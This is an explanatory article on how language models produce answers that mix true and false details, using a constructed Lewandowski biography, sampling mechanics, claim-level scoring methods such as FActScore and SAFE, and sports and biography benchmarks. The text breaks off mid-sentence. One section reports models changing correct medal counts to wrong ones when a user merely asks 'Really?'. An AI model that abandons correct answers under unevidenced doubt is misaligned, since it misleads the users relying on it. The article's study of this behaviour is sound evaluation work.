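# Language model answers that mix true and false details, with examples from sports records and biographies

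## What a partly false answer looks like and how a model writes it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, such as the replies of a chatbot like ChatGPT. Its answers to factual questions are often mostly correct but contain one false claim, called a false detail here. Sports records and short biographies show the problem well because they contain facts that a reader can look up, such as a birthplace or a title.

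The following answer about the footballer Robert Lewandowski is a constructed example, not the output of any particular model:

> Robert Lewandowski, born in Warsaw in 1988, is a striker. He won the Champions League with Bayern Munich and the World Cup with Poland. In 2022 he moved to Barcelona. He has twice won FIFA's award for best men's player, and he is Poland's record goalscorer.

The answer makes eight simple claims, and seven of them are true. Chicago Fire FC's announcement of his signing, *A Defining Moment in Chicago Sports* (2026), confirms his birthplace, year of birth, position, Champions League title with Bayern, move to Barcelona in 2022 and scoring record. FIFA (2022) reported that he had won its award for 2021, after winning it for 2020.

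The claim that Lewandowski won the World Cup is false. Poland has never won the tournament, and its best results, third places in 1974 and 1982, came before he was born. He played in it twice, in 2018, when Poland went out in the group stage, and in 2022, when it lost to France in the round of 16. He did win the FIFA Club World Cup with Bayern, which is a different competition, so a hasty search for his name and "World Cup winner" could seem to confirm the false claim.

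*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports this kind of error in small Polish models, which often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship title for Lewandowski. The true claims around such an error make it harder to catch. A reader who checks Lewandowski's birthplace and his move to Barcelona will find both correct, but those checks don't show whether he won the World Cup.

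### How a model generates an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Bielik v3 Small* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the models that Brzezinka later tested. Their list has 32,000 entries, and words in the Polish text of the preamble to Poland's constitution averaged about 1.6 tokens each. A common word may be a single token, while a surname may take several.

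Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token on the list as the next one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $w_i$ is the token at position $i$.

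Picking the token is called sampling, because the program usually draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score that the model gives to token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "He won the Champions League with Bayern Munich and the" and, with invented numbers, that only three tokens can come next at temperature 1: "Bundesliga" with probability 0.5, "German" (as in German Cup) with 0.3 and "World" with 0.2. The first two lead to titles he did win, so one in five answers that reach this point will name a title he did not win. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, which lowers "World" to about 0.11. Always taking the most probable token would avoid the error here, but if "World"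 had been the most probable, it would produce the false title every time. Less randomness makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily true.

A model's answer can change a lot from one random draw to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

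The model calculates the probabilities using numbers called parameters. The two models in Ociepa and colleagues' report have 1.5 billion and 4.5 billion parameters. Developers set a model's parameters in two main stages.

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large collection of text. A training program compares the prediction with the token that comes next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Ociepa and colleagues used 292 billion tokens from 303 million documents, most of them Polish. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were already pretrained.

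After pretraining, a model continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it on example questions with good replies, and often on judgments about which of two replies is better. They often also aim to reduce false statements. The two stages can overlap. For example, the Bielik team also mixed its example instructions into the pretraining text.

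Training on a sentence about Lewandowski's birthplace makes small changes to parameters that many other sentences have also changed. Neither stage produces a list of facts marked true or false. Ordinary use does not change the parameters, and they are the model's only source of facts about him unless the product supplies search results or documents. Researchers call answering without such material closed-book answering.

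Both Bielik models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a row of numbers (1,536 of them in the smaller model), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller model and 60 in the larger. Each layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between words. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give to that word and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the word's vector. Later words are out of reach.
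- **The feed-forward layer** works on each word separately. It transforms the information that has collected in that word's vector and adds the result back.

In the example, attention can bring information from "Lewandowski", "won" and "Champions League" to the final "the", and the feed-forward layers can then process the combined information. After the last layer, one more calculation turns the vector at "the" into 32,000 scores, one for each token that might come next.

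### Why the false claim reads like the true ones

The model writes "Warsaw" and "World Cup" by the same process, and it never compares a finished claim with a record of Lewandowski's career.

After "He won the Champions League with Bayern Munich and the", the sentence needs a noun, and "won" restricts it to something a person can win. The genre narrows the choice further, because short biographies of athletes list honours and state them flatly, without "I think" or "possibly". A model learns both patterns from an enormous number of sentences about other people, so they apply whether or not it has stored another title for this player. If it has, that title may get most of the probability. Otherwise some title still has to come next, and the probability spreads over those that commonly appear in texts about famous footballers, such as the World Cup.

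The risk began a little earlier, with the word "and". The sentence would have been true if it had ended after "Bayern Munich", but after "and the" it needed another title. Once the model has written "World", "Cup" is almost certain to follow, and "with Poland" is then likely because Lewandowski does play for Poland. Most of the words in the false claim were therefore well predicted, and the error may have come in at a single token.

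The model's confident tone comes from training, as its grammar does. A token drawn at a probability of 0.2 looks the same in the answer as one drawn at 0.98, and the model adds "probably" only if training has made that word a likely next one.

After that, the model predicts later text partly from the false title. If the user asks for the year, the model may well answer "2018", the year of a real tournament in which he played. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) describe this tendency to "snowball" in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where a model elaborates on a false premise and keeps the text consistent with it.

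Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than to writing one word at a time, which people also do. On their analysis, pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know" or by only reciting that true text, but it would then be a poor model of language. A good model gives some probability to sentences that aren't in its training text. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, nothing in that text separates the true new sentences from the false ones.

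That argument concerns error rates in models straight out of pretraining, so it can't explain why one answer contains one particular title. It does show the limits of next-token prediction as an explanation. Prediction explains why the World Cup claim reads smoothly, but the reason the claim is false depends on what the model learned about Lewandowski and whether it used that knowledge.

### Hallucination and its near relatives

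Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research by Kalai and colleagues, defines them similarly as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

Researchers agree less about the definition than this suggests. Kim and colleagues reviewed papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue that an error should count as a hallucination only if it expresses no doubt. If the claim were false, "I'm not sure, but he may have won the World Cup" would then be an error but not a hallucination. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucinations should be distinguished from errors that express doubt, and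 four said their own work had done so. The stricter definition seems right for anyone who has to rely on an answer, because expressed doubt shows them where to check.

Definitions also differ in whether they judge whole responses or individual claims. Kalai and colleagues treat a response as an error if it contains any plausible falsehood, so the Lewandowski answer is an error even though seven-eighths of its claims are correct. When claims are judged individually, a false detail is a hallucination. Several other kinds of wrong answer resemble it.

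A false answer is easiest to detect when its subject is invented. Brzezinka gives "Roman Lewandowicz" as an example of a made-up but plausible name for a Polish athlete. If a model supplies him with a club and a birthplace, the whole biography is invented, and a search for the name should raise suspicion at once. A partly false answer about Robert Lewandowski is harder to detect because a search for his name turns up thousands of pages that support most of it.

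Some false details in an answer are outdated facts. "Lewandowski plays for Barcelona" was correct until the summer of 2026. Reuters reported his move on 29 June in *Soccer-Lewandowski joins Chicago Fire on deal until 2028* (Nair, 2026). Numbers go out of date even faster. The same article gives him 89 goals for Poland, and by early December he had 92. A model whose training text ends before such a change can't reflect it without search. Whether to call the result a hallucination is partly a matter of taste. Kim and colleagues count confident errors of this kind, though they happen because the facts changed and can be corrected with a newer source.

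Some errors are copied from training text. Kalai and colleagues note that this text inevitably contains mistakes and half-truths, which a model can reproduce. They also mention a rival definition of hallucination as a statement not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a copied error is not a hallucination, although it misleads the reader just as much. Sources can also disagree without one being clearly wrong. Chicago Fire FC lists Lewandowski as Poland's captain since 2013, while other biographies give 2014; he first led the team in a match in March 2013. An answer that gives either year is right by one source and wrong by another, so a checker has to choose a source before counting errors.

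Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something you believe is false with the intent to deceive. The World Cup sentence isn't evidence of either the belief or the intent, because it would look the same whether the model had no relevant fact stored, had one and failed to use it, or had been trained to mislead. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the sentence.

The word "hallucination" has critics, partly because it suggests a mind that perceives things. Kalai and colleagues use it but note that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that patients produce to fill gaps in what they remember, without intending to deceive. This fits the behaviour better, since nothing in the Lewandowski answer resembles seeing what isn't there, but it also borrows from human psychology. Others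 prefer "fabrication", the choice of about 40% of researchers in a survey that Kim and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persist however one rewords the question, which they attribute to missing or inaccessible knowledge. One wrong answer is therefore not enough evidence to call the World Cup title a confabulation in their sense, because the term implies a particular cause.

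## Splitting an answer into claims and counting the false ones

"Mostly correct" is too vague for comparing two answers or two models. Researchers put a number on it by checking an answer one claim at a time:

1. Split the text into atomic claims. Each contains one piece of information and is true or false by itself.
2. Choose a source of truth, such as Wikipedia, a sports federation's records or web search results.
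3. Label each claim *supported* if the source confirms it, *contradicted* if the source rules it out, and *unverifiable* if the source doesn't settle it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. This share is the answer's factual precision.

For the Lewandowski answer, the source can be his club's announcement, FIFA's report on its award and the list of World Cup winners.

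| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Lewandowski was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Lewandowski was born in 1988 | Supported |
| Lewandowski is a striker | Supported |
| Lewandowski won the Champions League with Bayern Munich | Supported |
| Lewandowski won the World Cup with Poland | Contradicted |
| Lewandowski moved to Barcelona in 2022 | Supported |
| Lewandowski has twice won FIFA's award for best men's player | Supported |
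| Lewandowski is Poland's record goalscorer | Supported |

Seven of the eight claims are supported, so factual precision is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Some claims have to be rewritten so that they can be checked on their own. In the answer, "the World Cup with Poland" has no subject or verb, so the fifth claim needs "won" from earlier in the sentence and the name in place of "he". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it means.

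### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made the procedure a standard measure with *FActScore*. They used biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from many countries and professions and of widely varying fame, and prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. Freelancers split each biography into claims, starting from a model's draft list, and other freelancers checked every relevant claim against the English Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography. Where two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

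For an answer $y$ with the set of atomic claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out of the average, which helped ChatGPT, since it declined about 14% of the prompts.

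InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. These scores are for products from the first months of the chatbot boom and don't show how good today's models are, but the method is still useful.

Min and colleagues also automated the checking. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether each claim is true. Its best versions estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points of the human score. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but it often gave a worse overall estimate because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support. The smaller model made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. An accurate overall score is enough for ranking models, but it doesn't show which of an athlete's listed titles is false.

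A single Wikipedia page also leaves out many true details. Zhao and colleagues mention a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirmed the claim, but Flaherty's page did not, so FActScore counted it as an error.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. They published it with LongFact, a collection of prompts for long answers on many topics besides people. SAFE splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model writes a search query and reads the results, five times by default, before it gives a verdict.

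To test how reliable such verdicts are, Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from generated biographies, using the whole internet, and took the majority view as correct. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.48% of the claims and FActScore on 69.97%. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. Zhao and colleagues' own tool checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for whatever Wikipedia doesn't support. It reached 89.31% agreement in about seven minutes per answer. An independent test of this ranking would be useful, since Zhao and colleagues built one of the tools.

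Even with an agreement rate of 84%, a checker would misjudge about one claim in an answer as short as the Lewandowski example, which has only one false claim.

### Choices that change the score

The size of the claims alone can change the score considerably. The Lewandowski answer has four sentences, one of which contains the false title, so counting by sentence gives 75%. Splitting the answer more finely than the table does raises the score. If "moved to Barcelona" and "moved in 2022" are separate claims, as are "won FIFA's award" and "won it twice", and if "played for Bayern" and "has played for Poland" also count, then eleven of the twelve claims are true and the score is 91.7%.

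People apply the rule of one fact per claim loosely, even in published examples. *It's All Training* (2026) illustrates its scoring with a text about the Roman general Scipio Africanus. One of the resulting "atomic" facts, that he lived from 236 to 183 BCE, contains two dates. If a model got only one of them wrong, the whole claim would count as false.

Language models now do most of the splitting, and they don't always split the same answer the same way. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, a tool that extracts only verifiable claims and checks them by web search. VeriScore produced the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers.

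Splitting an answer into claims solves most of the problem of partly correct statements. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and they rejected a "partly supported" label because people would disagree about when to use it. One of their examples is a generated sentence that dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. Splitting gives one true claim, that he became a citizen, and one false claim, the date. Another text described the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. That claim can't be split into a true part and a false part, although it is closer to the truth than a completely invented award would be.

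Every claim also counts equally. Lewandowski's position on the field counts as much as a World Cup title, so 87.5% reflects how many claims failed but not how much the failure matters.

FActScore's "not supported" label covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that the source doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity that had this label. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were matters of opinion, and three were true claims that the annotators had marked wrongly. The other two were an irrelevant statement and a claim on which Wikipedia was inconsistent.

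Automatic checkers have the same problem. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. About a third of the rejected claims were therefore not errors, and "correcting" every rejected claim would damage many true ones.

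*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) deals with this by reporting precision in two ways. With $S$ supported, $C$ contradicted and $U$ unverifiable claims, they are

$$\text{strict precision} = \frac{S}{S+C+U} \qquad \text{verifiable precision} = \frac{S}{S+C}$$

Suppose a checker had a less complete source for the Lewandowski answer and couldn't settle two of the true claims. Strict precision would fall to 5/8, or 62.5%, while verifiable precision would be 5/6, or 83%. Strict precision is lower when the source has gaps, but verifiable precision leaves out any invention the source doesn't cover. The second problem is arguably worse, because sources seldom list the prizes a person did not win. It is best to report the number of confirmed, false and unsettled claims.

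Another test by Amatya and colleagues shows how much the source matters. They checked biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers, and it also changed their ranking. All of these were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the absolute scores would be different for a current model, but a twenty-point gap between two reasonable sources makes it hard to compare scores across papers.

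Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer that says only "Lewandowski is a striker" scores 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a text on Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen after all. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the version with the highest precision on biographies had learned to reply in a few words, and averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

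Longer answers cover more but tend to be less precise. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at around 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. A precision score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of coverage. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims. VeriScore estimates coverage, or recall, by dividing that number by the median number of claims per answer in the dataset. The median depends on which models are compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the models could move the combined precision and recall score for identical answers by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can also raise its count of supported claims by adding true statements that have little to do with the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points.

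The precision score also depends on how it is averaged. The untrained Llama model in that study produced 27.6 claims per biography on average, of which 12.0 were supported. Pooling all the claims gives a precision of 43%. The published figure is 35% because it averages the scores of individual biographies. A short, inaccurate biography therefore lowers the average as much as a long one, and a biography with no checkable claims counts as zero.

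### Why a high average still leaves an error

Someone who wants to publish a biography probably cares less about average precision than about whether everything in it is true. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and suppose the claims are independent, meaning that one being false doesn't change the chances of the others. The probability that all of them are true is

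$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Exactly one false claim can occur in 20 different places, so its probability is

$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$$

The remaining 26% of answers contain two or more false claims. A model that gets 95% of its claims right will thus give a completely correct answer only 36% of the time, and will most often give an answer with exactly one false claim. For 95% of such answers to be free of errors, the model would have to get about 99.7% of its claims right.

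The news site Aigazine reported two error rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the company's tests of the model. With thinking on, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The model may have had web search during these tests, so the figures are not a safe guide to its accuracy without search.

Treating the claims as independent and equally likely to be true is only an approximation. Unequal chances make little difference. If ten of the 20 claims are certain and the other ten are each 90% likely to be true, the average is still 95%, the chance of no false claims becomes 35%, and the chance of exactly one becomes 39%.

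Dependence between claims could matter more. If a model confuses two athletes with the same surname, the birthplace, the club and the titles may all be wrong. Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in biographies written by GPT-4o as right or wrong, then measured how each result correlated with those that followed. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1, and they found no significant correlation between claims further apart.

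They also planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model write the rest. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over the whole remainder it rose slightly. In these biographies, an early mistake did not make the rest less accurate, though a false title can still lead to a false year when the user asks for one, as in the snowballing that Kim and colleagues describe.

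Differences in accuracy between answers distort the calculation more than correlations between claims within an answer. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision was about 80% for the most widely mentioned people and 16% for the rarest. Zhao and colleagues' correlations don't capture this difference, because they compare each claim with the average for its own biography. When errors are concentrated in some answers, more of the others have none. Suppose half of the biographies are about famous people and each of their claims is 99% likely to be true, while claims in the other half are 91% likely to be true. The overall average is still 95%, but 48% of the answers are completely correct and 23% contain exactly one error. The figures of 36% and 38% are therefore a rough guide to a typical answer, and the chance for a particular answer depends heavily on whom it is about.

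### Recent measurements

The broadest recent test is Giordano and Razniewski's *Beyond Questions* (2026). In September and October 2026, they gave 20 models the names of 500 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia and asked for all the facts the models knew, each written as an entity, a relation and an attribute. The reference for each subject was its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. For every model they sampled 1,000 claims in each of five runs, and a language model, Gemma 4, compared each claim with the ten most relevant passages. They separately measured recall, the share of facts in the reference that the model had given.

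Across all models, the passages contradicted 7.0% of the claims and did not settle another 43.8%. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The fourth column, verifiable precision, is calculated from the first and third.

| Model | Supported | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Verifiable precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 61.2 | 36.8 | 2.0 | 97 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 96 | 25.0 |
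| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 56.7 | 4.1 | 91 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 28.2 | 4.7 | 93 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 36.0 | 5.8 | 91 | 24.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 71 | 6.7 |

GPT-5 Mini had the lowest contradiction rate of the 20 models, and Llama 4 Scout had the highest. Llama 4 Scout had higher strict precision than Gemini 3 Flash, but its verifiable precision was 20 points lower and it covered far less. GPT-5.4's contradiction rate was close to the rate of one false claim in 20 in the calculation above.

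The contradicted claims are mostly ordinary details. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, but Wikipedia gives 1970. Another gave the Canadian football player Jerome Messam's birth date as 20 February 1984 instead of 2 April 1985.

These percentages can be too high or too low. They can be too high because Gemma 4, which agreed with human judgments on 83% of a small sample, will have wrongly marked some claims as contradictions. They can be too low because false claims, such as an invented minor award, can be classed as unverifiable. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the unverifiable claims to the limits of the benchmark, and they are partly right, since the ten passages sometimes missed a fact that was elsewhere in the reference.

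They also tested three models on 100 subjects from each of ten categories, and all three did worst on people, mainly because of low recall. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people. The passages contradicted 5.0% of the claims it did make, compared with 20.8% of Llama 4 Scout's.

In an earlier test of nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, a score that combines precision and recall rose from 0.19 to 0.51, with some drops along the way. Most of the gain came from recall, meaning that the newer models stated more of what was in the reference. Precision stayed between 60% and 86%.

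A much smaller test avoids the problem of an incomplete source. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known, and he can judge claims about his life that no website covers. His abstract mentions 29 models, but the full ranking lists 33. Of the 33, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, Grok 4 made nine, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

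Many of the errors were close to the truth. Several models gave 2007 or 2009 as the year of his doctorate, which was 2008, or placed it at the wrong French university. Grok 3 credited him with a program called AstOrGen, but the one he wrote is called Astor. Other details were invented, such as an interest in photography and an award from the Association for Computing Machinery, both from Grok 4.

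The test covers only one person and counts errors but not claims. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 Nano, one of the models with no errors. Zero errors may therefore reflect a short answer as much as good knowledge, but they do show that a model can write about a little-known person without inventing anything.

Companies publish less detail for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and reports that it makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counted how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in everyday use because the conversations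 were chosen for being difficult.

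## Which details are most likely to be wrong

If a checker has time for only two or three lookups, the claims to suspect first are derived facts and rare facts. Derived facts depend on several other facts. For example, a country's place in a medal table depends on the medals of many countries. Rare facts appear only a few times in the training data.

A checker should also expect wrong values more often than complete inventions. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) classifies the false passages in answers by Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic language model. Of those passages, 58.9% contradicted an established fact and 11.1% were fabrications. Most of the others didn't fit the context. These proportions come from one fairly small model, but they are consistent with the wrong years and birth dates found in biographies by Monperrus and by Giordano and Razniewski.

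### Medal counts and medal ranks

Choi, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Medal Matters*, asked 12 language models two kinds of question about the Olympic Games from 1964 to 2022. 596 questions asked how many gold, silver and bronze medals a given country won at a given Games. Another 304 asked which country finished at a given rank, from first to tenth, excluding ties. They took the correct answers from the official Olympic website.

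The models answered closed-book at temperature 0. The prompts included an instruction to give only the numbers or only the country's name, and two worked examples from the 1960 Games to show the format.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. The "change" columns show how many percentage points this rose or fell after the user expressed doubt in a follow-up.

| Model | Gold medals | Change | Total medals | Change | Country at a rank | Change |
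|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 88.9 | −1.0 | 80.5 | −1.9 | 39.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.3 | −3.5 | 86.7 | −19.5 | 33.2 | −8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6 | −2.0 | 85.9 | −4.7 | 34.5 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.9 | −6.6 | 84.2 | −20.3 | 15.8 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.1 | −4.9 | 64.8 | −10.6 | 23.7 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1 | −4.7 | 26.9 | −4.7 | 23.4 | −4.6 |
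| Qwen2-7B | 14.9 | −1.0 | 4.7 | +0.8 | 13.5 | +1.6 |

The best models gave the right number of gold medals about 90% of the time, but none of the 12 models reached 40% on ranks. Guessing at random among the top ten countries would be right 10% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better. Qwen2-7B scored nearly the same on counts and ranks, but only because it also got most of the counts wrong.

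### Why a rank is harder than a count

Choi and colleagues conclude that language models don't link related facts as people do, and they see this as a basic limit of training by next-token prediction. Their scores don't require so strong a conclusion. To work out which country finished third, a model needs the medal counts of every country that might have finished near the top. Suppose it needs ten counts and recalls each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are right is

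$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

This is close to the best models' scores on ranks, and the calculation assumes nothing unusual about how they organise knowledge. The match is partly luck. A wrong count doesn't always change the order of the countries, which would raise the score, but ranking countries tied on gold also requires correct silver counts, which would lower it.

The prompt also made the models name the country immediately, without showing any working. A person with the same question would probably write down the leading countries' gold medal counts and then sort them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step prompting can improve results on similar tasks, and that their findings don't show that models are unable to work out ranks when the prompt supplies the counts.

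But faulty counts can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro recalled gold medals as well as GPT-4o did but scored 24 points lower on ranks. GPT-4o may have memorised the ranks better, since they appear in medal tables, or it may have been better at comparing counts without writing them down.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested that kind of comparison by training models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew which facts were in the training data. A model that could give everyone's birth month still couldn't determine whether a person's month was even-numbered unless it wrote the month down first. Models also did barely better than chance when comparing two people on an attribute with 100 ranked options, such as university, even after 2.5 million training examples. To do better, they had to be trained to write out the facts before comparing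 them, and had to write them out during the test too.

These results partly support Choi and colleagues, since the models held facts that they couldn't combine directly. But the models failed because they didn't write out the steps, which many current models can do by thinking before they answer. A model that first lists the medal counts can then sort them, although an error in the list can still produce the wrong rank. A better test of the original conclusion would use only Games for which a model had recalled every relevant count, and would ask for the rank both with and without room to write out the counts.

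Allen-Zhu and Li also found that part of a fact can be harder to produce than the whole. Some of their models gave a full date of birth correctly but struggled when asked only for the year. A correct full date in one answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will get the year right on its own.

Ranks have a further problem, because more than one country can correctly be called third. *Bayes-ically fair* (2025) describes the standard order, which puts gold medals first, and alternatives based on total medals or medals per inhabitant. When the Beijing Winter Games closed in 2022, China was third by gold medals and Germany was third by total medals. The United States later passed China in the standard order, after the Russian team lost the figure skating team title in a doping case. A checker needs to know which order an answer uses and when its source was last updated.

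Models also have trouble with counting questions outside sport. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on nine kinds of task. One task asked how many items meet a condition, such as how many planets have names beginning with a certain letter. The model had to give the number before listing the items. On average, 63% of the items in GPT-4's lists were wrong, whereas 13% of its claims in biographies failed the check. Both figures are for an old model, and the tasks differ in more than the need to count. Still, asking for the total before the list is a poor way to get an accurate total or an accurate list.

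### What happens when the user asks "Really?"

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep their answers when questioned. After each answer, the user wrote "Really?" and asked the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" and to correct its answer if it began with "No". The user gave no evidence that anything was wrong.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet first gave the right number of gold medals in 534 of the 596 cases. After the user expressed doubt, it changed 20 right answers to wrong ones and corrected eight wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by two percentage points. Across the 12 models, accuracy fell in 56 of 60 comparisons, which covered gold, silver, bronze and total medals and ranks. The four exceptions were the rank scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-7B, and Qwen2-7B's totals. These scores were all low to begin with, so most of the answers the models could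 change were already wrong.

The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro each lost about 20 points on total medals, but the August version of GPT-4o lost no more than two points on any measure.

The format may have made the models too ready to change their answers. Each task had two worked examples, one in which the model stood by its first answer and one in which it admitted a mistake and corrected it. A model that imitated these examples would withdraw half of its answers. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a bare "Really?" would turn a right answer into a wrong one in ordinary use, but it does show that a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. In the 28 cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched between right and wrong, its first answer was right in 20.

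### Later sports tests

All 12 models in *Medal Matters* date from 2024 or earlier, and the later sports tests don't repeat its comparison of counts with ranks. *Let's Play Across Cultures* (2025) tested models in several languages on sports history, rules and match situations, and larger models generally did better.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a trial of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 26 questions about winners of the World Series, the Super Bowl and Grand Slam tennis tournaments. The model answered 23 incorrectly and declined the other three. Six of the questions were about events after its training data ended, but it also failed all ten about well-known winners. When asked who won the men's French Open in 2023, it replied that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final. Djokovic actually won the final, against Casper Ruud.

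Those questions required one stored fact each and no ranking, so the need to combine facts can't explain the errors. The trial is too small to give a reliable error rate, and little can be concluded from it about the largest models. It does show that a small enough model can fail to recall even a famous fact.

### How fame and model size affect recall

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model size and topic frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with public catalogues. Each reference received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance.

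Smith and colleagues couldn't count how often each topic appeared in the training data, so they used the number of works about it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million works on climate change to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

For 16 models of known size, the following equation fitted the results best:

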